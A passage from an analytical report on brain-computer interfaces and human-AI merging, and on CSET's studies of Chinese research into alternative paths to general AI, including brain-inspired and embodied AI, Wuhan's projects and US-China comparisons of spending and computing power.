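| Card and colleagues, trying to speak aloud | 31 | Over 99% |
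| Card and colleagues, mouthing silently | 50 | 96.5% |

Card's participant averaged 56 words a minute in daily life, but the accuracy above 99% came from slower tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen. When he chose his own words, he rated 53% of sentences completely correct without any correction, corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% mostly correct. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. Each day, a carer spent about 20 minutes connecting cables to his head and starting the computers, which were on a cart.

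Paradromics, an American company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had spoken to her grandchildren by phone through a newer, fully implanted wireless BCI. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn't Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the device has more than 400 electrodes and also worked when she only imagined speaking. The company plans to enrol ten people, so the evidence is still very limited.

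For moving a cursor, researchers often ask people to click on highlighted squares in a grid and calculate:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

On a grid of 1,025 squares, one correct click a second gives 10 bits a second. Card's participant reached 2.9 bits a second with electrodes in a speech area of the brain. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, Elon Musk's company Neuralink says that several of its participants have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, about the same as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10. The company also says that some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that one fed himself with a robotic arm.

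### Is the connection the bottleneck?

Musk has long argued that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI, because typing and speech are so slow. To compare BCIs with speech, we can convert words into bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per character, because readers can predict most of the letters. At five characters a word, this gives:

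| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Card's participant in daily life | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest system in the speech table | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

These BCIs therefore run at a third to a half the speed of speech, before accounting for mistakes. If a quarter of 78 words a minute are wrong, only about 59 are right. Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adds that accuracy figures can mislead if they cover only the words a system supports. A BCI with a 50-word vocabulary could get 99% of those words right and still leave its user unable to say most things.

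*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. It gives similar figures for typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. It predicts that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through a brain-computer interface, so a telephone would be fast enough.

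The number depends on what researchers count. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that it leaves out unconscious work, such as the constant corrections that keep a person upright. This matters if a BCI is to control a robot body, but less if it is used to give an AI instructions, which people choose deliberately. A 2019 study of 17 languages put speech higher, at 39 bits a second, because it accounted for less of listeners' ability to predict what comes next. By that measure, BCIs would still be slower than speech.

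Today's BCIs can't show whether 10 bits a second is a true limit. They mostly decode attempted movements, so they are only about as fast as people can attempt those movements. Paradromics detected imagined speech, but imagined speech is already in words. To go much faster, a device would have to read ideas before the person had put them into words.

Even a perfect connection might not save much time. If someone spends ten minutes of an hour's work typing instructions to an AI, eliminating the typing time would make the work only 1.2 times as fast. Card's participant had his BCI running for 3,800 hours, but producing his two million words at his average speed would have taken only about 580 hours.

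### Would a person joined to an AI be more capable?

In *The Merge*, Vance describes "the Merge" as Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. A BCI would make the combination more capable only if a person connected to an AI could do things that the same person couldn't do with the same AI on a screen. The trials described above don't test this, because they aim to restore abilities that people have lost. Current speech BCIs also send nothing back to the brain, so the person would still have to see or hear the AI's reply.

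The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces are an unlikely route to intelligence far above the human level. Implants carry risks such as infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the same benefits from a screen and keyboard. The eyes already give the brain plenty of data, and sending more wouldn't make people think faster unless the brain also got better at making sense of it. Most of the brain is involved in making sense of data, so an implant that improved this would have to be something like an artificial brain, and anyone who could build one could run it on an ordinary computer without surgery. Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

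Results since 2014 have weakened some of these arguments. Neuralink said in January 2026 that its implant had caused no serious adverse events. Machine learning has also made it much easier to learn one person's neural patterns. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes a decoder that identified the words a man was trying to say with 99.6% accuracy, using a 50-word vocabulary and 30 minutes of training data. Researchers could train that decoder because they knew which words he was attempting, but they have no such labels for what someone understands about a subject like chemistry.

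Another reply is that BCIs can collect information people don't deliberately send, such as whether they are tired, distracted or upset, and so avoid the limit of 10 bits a second. Riesenhuber considers this a promising use even for devices worn on the scalp. This information might help an AI assistant decide when to interrupt, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone solve more difficult problems.

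Others want people to merge with machines mainly for safety. In 2017 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that this might happen between 2025 and 2075. According to Inc. Russia, he saw it as the best scenario for humanity's survival alongside superintelligent AI. That may be a reason to want a BCI once such an AI exists, but it doesn't address Bostrom's argument, because it doesn't show how a BCI would help create one.

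Bostrom's central point still seems right. The abilities of a person and an AI linked by an implant would depend mostly on the AI, and an AI doesn't need an implant to work with people. The pair's advantage over the AI alone may not last either. In the 2000s, teams of people and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but the programs are now so strong that a person adds little.

### Would the combination count as AGI?

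If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, such an adult connected to an AI meets the definition even if the AI contributes nothing. The test therefore has to apply to the AI alone. If the AI passes, it is already AGI and the interface was unnecessary. Otherwise, the combined system may be very capable, but its general intelligence still comes from the person.

Hannas and colleagues use the term "hybrid intelligence" for a combination in which human intentions direct an increasingly capable system. That seems a better name for it than AGI. It resembles the component reading, except that the other main part is a brain, which isn't artificial. It also couldn't be copied a million times like software, because each copy would need another person.

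### Could brain recordings train or guide AI?

This claim requires brain recordings to contain something useful that text, video and ordinary feedback don't, and researchers to collect enough of it. It doesn't require anyone to merge with a machine. Collecting enough is a serious problem, because Card's participant produced about two million words, while an LLM's training text contains more than seven million times as many.

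Recordings could still help as a small addition to other data. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to name objects and also to imitate patterns of activity in the visual cortex of mice. The networks were better at recognizing distorted images. But the data came from animal experiments rather than BCIs, and improved image recognition is still far from general intelligence.

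A person's brain signals could also serve as feedback. In a 2017 experiment at MIT and Boston University, a robot sorted objects into two bins while a person watched, wearing a device that recorded brain signals from the scalp. When the device detected the brain's response to a mistake, the robot could change its choice. This works, but the signal carries about as much information as pressing a button to report an error. A button is also cheaper and more reliable for anyone who can press one.

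### Could recordings reveal mechanisms to copy?

For brain recordings to help build general intelligence, they would have to show how the brain does something that AI does badly, such as learning for years without forgetting. Engineers would then have to turn that finding into a method that works better than existing ones.

BCIs are not well placed to provide this. An implant with 256 electrodes has about three for every billion neurons in the brain, and surgeons place them to restore speech or movement, not to study memory or reasoning. Researchers have made discoveries with BCIs, such as finding signals for intended hand movements in an area known for speech. This helps people design BCIs, but it doesn't suggest a new learning algorithm. So far, AI has mostly helped BCI research rather than the reverse. For example, Card and colleagues improved their decoder by switching to a transformer.

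### What did CSET find in China?

In a 2024 CSET study, Hannas and colleagues examined whether Chinese scientists are working towards BCIs that enhance healthy people. They searched several databases for papers on BCIs from 2020 to 2022 and found 1,562 with Chinese affiliations. Two neuroscientists independently judged whether each paper showed a current or potential use for enhancing cognition, beyond restoring lost functions. Both said yes for only 106. The team added 35 papers from elsewhere, looked for related work through co-authors and references, and had the experts review the results, which left 663 papers. A similar search found 346 patents, of which 114 passed review.

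About 84% of the papers had no co-authors from foreign institutions. Many tried to extract better signals from scalp recordings, and a surprising number tried to detect emotions. Hannas and colleagues judged China's non-invasive research comparable to that of other advanced countries and its implant research close behind. They concluded that China wants to "merge" human and artificial intelligence and has realistic ways to do it.

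There is better evidence that Chinese organizations want to merge human and machine intelligence than that they have a realistic way to do it. The Chinese company NeuraMatrix openly states this aim. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the state-backed China Brain Project names human-machine hybrid intelligence as an explicit goal, unlike the American BRAIN Initiative. Hannas and colleagues also cite Chinese guidelines from February 2024 as an unambiguous statement of the goal, but the passages they describe only define "augmentative" BCIs as a category of research.

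The 663 papers are weaker evidence of how common the aim is, because the experts selected them for their potential to enhance people. Both experts had accepted only about 7% of the papers in the original search. The study also didn't apply the same method to American papers, so it can't show that China puts more of its BCI research into enhancement than the United States does. A better scalp decoder might help stroke patients or gamers, or it might help no one, whatever its inventor intended.

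### Chinese trials since then

China's policy has since become more ambitious, at least for industry. In 2025 seven government departments called for key technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential BCI companies by 2030.

Nearly all of the trials are medical. Chen, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*, counted 134 registered trials by June 2026, 40 of them registered in the first half of that year. About 79% used non-invasive devices, 65% were for stroke patients, and only four trials put electrodes into the cortex. The count excludes studies of healthy people, so it doesn't measure how much enhancement research there is.

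In March 2026 China approved NEO, an implant that rests on the brain's outer covering and helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects. Chen and colleagues believe it is the first approved device of its kind anywhere. Its developers had tested it on four people and then on another 32 in 11 hospitals. China is therefore ahead in getting this kind of implant approved, while foreign groups have more experience with fast communication and long-term implants, but neither lead is much evidence of who is closer to general intelligence.

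### Neuralink and Merge Labs in late 2026

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start its first pivotal trial, a study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). By then, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work, up from 12 with implants in September 2025. That is quick growth for brain surgery, but the implant is still far from widespread use. Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) reports that Musk had planned high-volume production and fully automated surgery for 2026.

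Neuralink has also patented a different design, in which neurons grown outside the body would be laid on the surface of the brain and grow into it (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals back. This might avoid some of the damage that wires cause and allow many more connections, but a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

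Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid electrodes. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports that it launched in January with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. It describes itself as a long-term research lab and plans to connect to neurons through molecules and ultrasound. Ultrasound can detect changes in blood flow in the brain, but blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, while Card's decoder updates every 80 milliseconds. A device that relied on blood flow alone might cover much more of the brain than Neuralink's, but it would have difficulty keeping up with speech.

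## What has CSET found about Chinese research on general AI?

CSET's BCI study belongs to a series that William Hannas, a former CIA specialist in open sources on China, and Huey-Meei Chang have led since 2020. Their teams read Chinese papers, policy documents, news reports and institute websites to work out what Chinese researchers are doing and why. They conclude that China is following more paths to AGI than the United States is. The series gives good evidence that China is following several paths, but very little evidence of how this compares with the United States, because the teams haven't examined American research in the same way.

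### The early studies, 2020 to 2023

The first study, *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), looked at Chinese work on brain-inspired AI. According to a later summary by CSET, it used a machine-generated sample of 352 Chinese papers in ten areas, with an average publication date of 2016. The team also surveyed two groups of Chinese AI researchers in 2020. About 74% thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, rising to 83% among specialists in brain-inspired AI, who have an obvious reason to favor their own field. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports these percentages without the number of respondents and treats such survey data as indeterminate.

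The 2022 report asked who in China was taking what steps towards general AI. The team chose institutions for their standing, achievements, publications and stated aims, and sorted them into three lists of ten:

| List | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mainstream approaches based on large amounts of data | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |
| Brain-inspired AI | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Fudan University |
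| BCIs and brain-like chips | Tsinghua University, NeuraMatrix |

The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is on two of the lists, so they include 29 different institutions. The lists show that all three kinds of research exist in China, but not how China divides its effort among them, because each list has ten entries by design. Hannas and colleagues wrote that approaches based on big data received most of the resources and attention in China, as they did in the rest of the world.

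The sorting is also rough. BAAI is on the brain-inspired list, but it built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is on the big-data list, although its director, Zhu Songchun, is one of China's harshest critics of LLMs.

The 2022 report contains some of the few spending figures in the series. From incomplete data, the team found 118 grants that China's main science foundation made in 2018 and 2019 for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and BCIs. These grants totaled $13.7 million, averaging about $116,000 each. The total excludes two unusually large grants to researchers in Wuhan, worth $13 million together. Hannas and colleagues call the ordinary grants small by American standards but say that local funders usually add to them.

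The team admits that it recognized Wuhan's importance only later, although these two grants suggested it. A school at Wuhan University had ranked first for AI papers in a Chinese journal database in 2015 and second in 2020, and in May 2021 Huawei and the Institute of Automation announced a general AI platform in the city. The team published a separate report on Wuhan in 2025.

In 2023 CSET asked whether Chinese scientists were doing the research that their public claims about AGI implied. The team searched for papers published in Chinese and English from 2018 to 2022 in a dozen relevant categories, such as memory, reasoning, embodiment and brain-inspired AI. To choose the best papers, it gave two points for a subject expert's approval and one each for a good journal, an important funder, many citations and many downloads. A paper needed three points. The team then looked for more work by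 the same researchers. After several rounds of searching and pruning, it had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors.

The papers covered every category, and CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. The evidence seems good enough for that modest conclusion. But the papers can't show how much of Chinese AI research is aimed at AGI, because the team excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. The papers also can't show how LLMs compare with the alternatives, because LLMs were not a focus of the study.

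One of its best-known figures is probably too high. CSET says that five Beijing institutions account for 70% of the papers:

| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| BIGAI | 39 |
| **Total** | **587** |

The total is 69% of 850, but it counts a paper twice if researchers from two of these institutions co-wrote it. This must happen often, because the study's 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, or about 1,440 credits for 850 papers. The five institutions have about 41% of those credits, which still puts Beijing well ahead of any other city.

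Foreign partners played a smaller part. American affiliations appeared on 66 papers. UCLA was by far the most common foreign university because Zhu had run a research centre there until 2020.

CSET acknowledges other weaknesses in the study. Outsiders can't reproduce the expert judgments that decided which papers to include, the team couldn't read Chinese dissertations, and governments don't publish their most sensitive research. CSET also says that comparing China's investment in the alternatives with efforts elsewhere would be useful, but was not a goal of the study.

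### What do leading Chinese scientists think of LLMs?

By January 2025, LLMs had dominated AI for two years, and Hannas and colleagues were asking what Chinese scientists saw as the shortcomings of LLMs and what China was doing about them. They collected government plans, research papers and public statements by leading scientists, and concluded that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that LLMs alone will lead to general AI and is looking for other paths.

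The statements support this, but the scientists disagree about what to do with LLMs:

| Scientist | Role | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua professor and founder of the LLM company Zhipu | Add embodiment and ideas from the brain |
| Huang Tiejun | Founder of BAAI | Combine LLMs with embodied and brain-inspired AI |
| Zhang Yaqin | Dean of a Tsinghua AI institute and former president of Baidu | Combine LLMs with physical principles and structured knowledge |
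| Zeng Yi | Head of a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation | Copy the structure and mechanisms of the brain |
| Zhu Songchun | Director of BIGAI | Replace LLMs with agents that have values and set their own tasks |

Tang is the clearest example of a critic who still believes in LLMs. He has designed several and thinks scaling "still has a long way to go". He only doubts that scaling guarantees general AI. He wants models to be embodied in the world, and he thinks studying the brain could provide useful ideas, though an AI wouldn't have to work like one.

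Huang also expects scaling laws to keep working. He distinguishes three paths to general AI: models trained on big data, embodied models trained through reinforcement learning, and copies of the brain. He wants to combine all three. He objects that LLMs learn from a fixed collection of data, whereas an embodied system gains new abilities by interacting with its surroundings.

Zhang complains that LLMs use computing power inefficiently, don't truly understand the physical world and have "boundary issues". Hannas and colleagues take the last phrase to mean tokenisation, which is harder in Chinese because there are no spaces between words. It could also mean that models can't detect the limits of their own knowledge. Zhang would keep LLMs but connect them to models of physical laws and to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things.

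These three scientists hold versions of the component reading or the extended one, depending on how much they would add to LLMs. So do Xu Bo, who runs the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming. Xu and Pu expect embodiment to help LLMs progress towards general AI, and suggest improving or replacing the usual training method with learning rules closer to those of the brain, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

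Zeng's team said in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that people can build truly meaningful and beneficial AI only by mirroring the human brain and the mechanisms of evolution. This view leaves little room for LLMs, though the statement doesn't mention them. Zhu says explicitly that adding parameters to existing large models cannot produce general AI, and he compares China's progress with LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He also criticizes LLMs for lacking causal and mathematical reasoning, an objection that was more convincing before AI solved famous open problems in 2026.

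Some other scientists are nearly as negative. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, supports the view, which he attributes to Gary Marcus, that the current technical approach will never lead to real intelligence, no matter how ChatGPT develops. Li Wu, who directs a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University, says much the same about merely adding parameters.

The scientists made all these statements between October 2022 and July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so they weren't judging LLMs that had learned through RL to reason at length. Some may have changed their minds since. Hannas and colleagues did consider o1 but argued that it still had no core "reasoning engine".

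The statements are also hard to treat as a sample, because the report doesn't give figures for how many scientists the team considered or how many of them expected LLMs to be enough. It shows that prominent sceptics exist in China, including some who build LLMs, but not that sceptics are a majority.

### What do the 24 papers show?

The team then checked whether published research matched the public statements. It searched CSET's database for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that contained terms for both LLMs and general AI. This found 35 papers, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on LLM problems that stand in the way of general AI.

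The 24 papers deal with many problems, including weak reasoning, hallucination, poor social understanding, trouble with long texts and the cost of running models. Hannas and colleagues conclude that major parts of China's AI community doubt that more scale or more kinds of data will be enough, and are considering or pursuing alternatives.

But a scientist who studies a problem with LLMs may simply want better LLMs. Judging by their titles, at least six of the papers are about making language models, or closely related models, more useful. One is about adapting LLMs to specialised subjects, and another is about fine-tuning them more efficiently. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who went on to lead the prominent LLM companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI respectively, co-wrote one of the earliest, on controlling what a language model writes. Another paper argues that ChatGPT and similar systems have opened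 up a huge new space for research in economics and the social sciences, which seems like a reason to keep using them.

Many of the others test LLMs, for instance on logic, long documents or social intelligence. Such tests are useful both to people who want to improve LLMs and to people who want to replace them, so running them doesn't show which path the authors prefer.

Some of the papers support the claim that China is exploring other paths. Three come from the groups of Zeng Yi and Xu Bo and concern spiking networks, including a method for reducing catastrophic forgetting. One presents a chip that computes with light, and another is about learning new concepts from a few examples. However, Zhu's name is on six of the 24 papers and BIGAI's is on ten, so the sample depends heavily on one scientist and his institute.

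The report says little about the 39 papers that the expert reviewed but didn't highlight. They may have supported the same conclusion or been optimistic about LLMs, so we can't use the 24 papers to estimate how common scepticism is.

The policy documents are better evidence that the Chinese state wants several approaches. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI. Four of the five items in the technology section concern LLMs, covering algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. In the fifth, the city calls for new paths, including embodied and brain-inspired AI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, said that China should develop general AI in multiple ways.

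Hannas and colleagues think this strategy could give China an advantage, and compare it to the state support that helped China make at least 75% of the world's solar panels. A weakness of the comparison is that solar panels already worked when China began to invest heavily in them, and the main task was to make them better and cheaper. Nobody knows which of the alternatives to LLMs, if any, will produce general AI. Backing several is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but large-scale state investment can't be expected to work the same way until there is a design worth scaling.

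### Zhu's programme: small data, big tasks

Zhu describes LLMs as "big data, small task" systems, because they learn from trillions of tokens but have only one simple task, predicting the next token. He wants the opposite, an agent that learns from little data and can do a wide range of tasks. BIGAI, which he founded in Beijing in 2020 with support from the science ministry and the city, planned to employ a thousand researchers. One of its projects is Tong Tong, an experimental AI "child" that learns on its own and develops in stages by interacting with a simulated environment.

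The slogan has a good point behind it, since people learn from far less text than LLMs do. But "small task" is misleading, because a model has to translate or calculate to predict the next token of a translated sentence or a worked sum. One simple training goal can therefore teach many abilities. Developers also train LLMs on many other tasks after pretraining.

Zhu sets three requirements for general AI. It must handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. It must act autonomously and be able to set its own tasks. Values rather than data must drive it.

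For example, suppose a household robot has no instructions. It notices a puddle of milk on the floor and a hot pan that a child could reach. A value-driven robot would compare how much each possible action improves the things it cares about. If it thinks the pan has a 1% chance of causing an injury, and it counts an injury as 1,000 times as bad as a puddle, moving the pan is worth as much as wiping up ten puddles. The robot therefore moves the pan first, although nobody told it to. (The numbers are only an illustration, not Zhu's own method.)

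Zhu thinks such values would motivate an AI to explore and learn. They would also keep it safe, in Zhu's view, because it would share its users' values and wouldn't need rules added afterwards. BIGAI's Tong test therefore measures values as well as vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. The values fall into five categories, from basic ones that concern the AI itself to the values of a group.

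This moves the safety problem without solving it. Somebody still has to choose the figure of 1,000, and the robot has to recognise a dangerous pan in a kitchen it has never seen. If it misjudges the danger or learns the wrong values, its autonomy makes the error harder to correct. LLM developers face a similar problem when they use RL to teach models how to behave. Hannas and colleagues point out that this training may not carry over to new situations, but they offer no evidence that Zhu's method would.

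The CSET team also infers a political purpose. In its view, an AI driven by the Communist Party's values would stay within limits that China's leaders find comfortable and could reinforce the state's ideology, perhaps forever. Zhu's quoted remarks are broader. He says that trust between people depends on shared values, and that AI must understand human values before people can rely on it in important parts of the economy and daily life. The team's concern is still reasonable, because a system designed to follow any chosen set of values could follow the Party's.

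Zhu's ideas are clear enough to test, but the series reports few results. To support his argument, Zhu most needs an experiment in which one of BIGAI's agents outperforms leading LLMs across a wide range of tasks, and the series doesn't describe one.

### What has Wuhan built, and what is still a plan?

Zhu's ideas are part of a project in Wuhan, a city of major industries and universities in central China. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) asked how the city fits into China's plans for general AI. They read local news, government notices and institute websites, and found two projects in the same high-tech zone.

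In the first, the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's authorities are bringing AI to local industry and science. In the second, a Peking University institute with Zhu as its chief scientist is developing a "large-scale social simulator", a computer model of how people in a city behave. The report describes both as ways for AI to learn from a real environment and eventually become AGI. Here is how far they had come by May 2025:

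| Status | What the sources describe |
|---|---|
| In operation | An AI computing centre, a supercomputing centre, and a large multimodal model called Zidong Taichu |
| Released, according to its developers | Version 1.0 of the social simulator |
| Claimed by its developers | A virtual society of millions of people that predicts the long-term effects of policies |
| Planned or hoped for | Use across China, and growth into AGI |

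The first project, the AI computing centre, clearly exists. It opened in 2021, and by September 2024 it reportedly served 300 companies and had a capacity of 400 petaflops (400 million billion operations a second). That is modest for AI development. A single Nvidia H100, a common chip for training LLMs, performs about one petaflop at the precision developers often use, so the centre matches about 400 of these chips if it measures its capacity the same way.

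Zidong Taichu is also less of an alternative to LLMs than the report suggests. It is a large generative model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. Hannas and colleagues distinguish it from Western models because its developers want a system that can evolve in open and complex environments. But this is a goal, and many developers of LLM agents share it.

There is less evidence for the simulator. In June 2024 Wu Zhiqiang, the executive director of the Peking University institute in Wuhan, said the basic platform was complete. In October Zhu described version 1.0, which combines data on individuals, groups and public services. Developers can give simulated people different characteristics and values and watch them interact in a virtual city. If the government wanted to close a bridge, for instance, the program could predict traffic jams by letting each simulated commuter choose another route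 and adding up the choices. Zhu also listed early warning and monitoring population movements among its uses.

The report gives no figures for how accurate these predictions are. It also doesn't identify a decision that Wuhan's government made with the simulator's help, or show that the simulator controls anything in the city. It quotes a 2025 funding guide from China's science foundation as evidence of state backing. The quoted passage calls for realistic simulations with many agents but doesn't name the Wuhan project. It shows that the state wants this kind of research but doesn't confirm that the state supports this simulator.

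Hannas and colleagues are right to worry about surveillance. In February 2025, 16 researchers at Tsinghua University presented a simulated society for social experiments and used it to study subjects including the spread of inflammatory messages. A government could use such a tool to plan better bus routes or to suppress criticism, and neither use would require the simulator to be generally intelligent.

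The developers hope that exposing the AI to the whole range of human activity will make it more general, but the report describes no mechanism for this and no results that show it happening. A model may learn to predict crowds very well without learning to write software, prove a theorem or cook a meal.

### How quickly is embodied AI growing?

In December 2025 CSET examined China's growing interest in embodied AI, using policy documents, statements by scientists, a survey of research centres and a count of papers. Chinese support for the field is no longer limited to a few critics of LLMs. These are some of the main steps:

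| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing's measures on general AI list embodied AI among the "new paths" |
| November 2023 | The industry ministry calls for humanoid robots with a "brain" based on large AI models |
| October 2024 | A national standards guide defines stages of embodied AI, with AGI as the last |
| February 2025 | Beijing plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027 |
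| March 2025 | The national government's annual work report mentions embodied AI for the first time |
| October 2025 | The Communist Party's Central Committee includes it among technologies for faster development |

This is strong evidence that China wants an embodied AI industry, but weaker evidence that it sees robots as a replacement for LLMs, because the industry ministry wants to build the robots' brains from large models. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, likewise calls embodied AGI "the next step of large language models".

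To measure research activity, CSET searched titles and abstracts for "embodied AI", "embodied intelligence" and similar terms in English and Chinese. It counted papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with at least one author at a Chinese institution. The number rose briefly in early 2023, then began a steady rise in the next quarter and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Data for the third quarter were incomplete. The institutions with the most papers were:

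| Institution | City | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Beijing | 43 |
| Peking University | Beijing | 26 |
| Zhejiang University | Hangzhou | 17 |
| Beihang University | Beijing | 16 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing | 15 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Shanghai | 15 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Hefei | 15 |

Nine of the top 12 institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai. The numbers are quite small, though. Even Tsinghua published slightly less than one such paper a month.

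The trend is probably real, but it may reflect both more work on robots and a fashionable name for work researchers were already doing. A 2022 paper on robot grasping wouldn't appear in the count if neither its title nor its abstract contained the word "embodied". The count also doesn't show whether embodied AI grew faster than AI research as a whole. CSET links the brief rise in early 2023 to new research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but its own timeline has the Beijing centre opening in November, so that centre can't explain the rise.

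Even a real and rapid rise might have little to do with AGI. Manufacturers want robots that can handle different products, and city governments want new industries, whether or not these lead to general intelligence. CSET acknowledges that embodiment alone will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the research may simply produce more useful robots. It also says that outsiders struggle to judge how well Chinese teams transfer skills from simulation to the real world.

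### Would the same search find sceptics in America?

Hannas and colleagues begin their January 2025 report with Western critics of LLMs, and say that Chinese criticisms resemble those of international experts. A search for American papers that mention both LLMs and general AI would almost certainly turn up plenty of work on hallucination, weak reasoning and high costs. The team didn't run that search, so its 24 papers can't show that Chinese researchers are more sceptical than American ones.

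A fairer test would use the same search terms and dates for both countries. Reviewers who didn't know where the authors worked would sort all the papers by whether they improve LLMs, add something to them or try to replace them. If 30% of the Chinese papers and 10% of the American ones explored replacements, that would be good evidence of a difference. The reviewers would also need to report every paper they sorted, so readers could see more than the best examples.

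Papers and speeches would still be a poor guide to investment. A professor's speech praising brain-inspired AI and a company's expensive, year-long effort to train an LLM may each count as one source. Government plans are better evidence, but they often state targets rather than committed spending. Beijing's 100 billion yuan, for example, is the size of the industry it hopes to have. To learn how China divides its effort, CSET would need to add up the money, computing power and staff devoted to each approach, including spending by private companies.

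## How different are the Chinese and American research portfolios?

Because CSET's counts cover only China, testing its contrast takes outside figures on money, people, papers and computing power in both countries.

National totals are easy to find, but a portfolio is about shares. Suppose Country A spends $200 billion on LLMs and $10 billion on everything else, while Country B spends $20 billion and $4 billion. Country A spends more than twice as much on alternatives, but they make up 5% of its budget and 17% of Country B's. Economists and ecologists often turn such shares into an "effective number" of approaches:

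effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...)

Each p is one approach's share of the money. Country A scores 1.10 and Country B scores 1.38, while a country that split its money equally between the two approaches would score 2. CSET's claim that China follows more paths could mean that China tries more kinds of research, gives alternatives a larger share or spends more on them. In this example, Country B leads only in the share it gives to alternatives.

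### What do the national totals show?

The spending figures below come from Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), which takes its capital spending figures from a Goldman Sachs projection for five American and four Chinese companies. The computing figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). They use the Nvidia H100 chip as a unit so that different chips can be added together.

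| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest AI companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| A leading data centre, November 2026 | About 1.2 million H100s (Colossus 2, Tennessee) | 81,000 H100s (Horinger, Inner Mongolia) |

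Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. It expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. China's problem is chips rather than electricity. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the newest Nvidia chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would do 40% as much computing.

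The private investment figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and city vouchers that typically pay 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computers to train models.

A dollar also buys more research in China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at American labs. The same budget could therefore hire about eight times as many researchers, though the savings wouldn't extend to advanced chips.

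Researchers are hard to count by country. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese labs can also be very small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

China leads in the number of AI papers and in citations, according to Heffernan. The other figures here show that American AI is much better funded and has far more computing power. None of these figures separates work on LLMs from work on robots, vision and everything else, so they don't show which country has the more varied portfolio.

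### What does the Five-Year Plan ask for?

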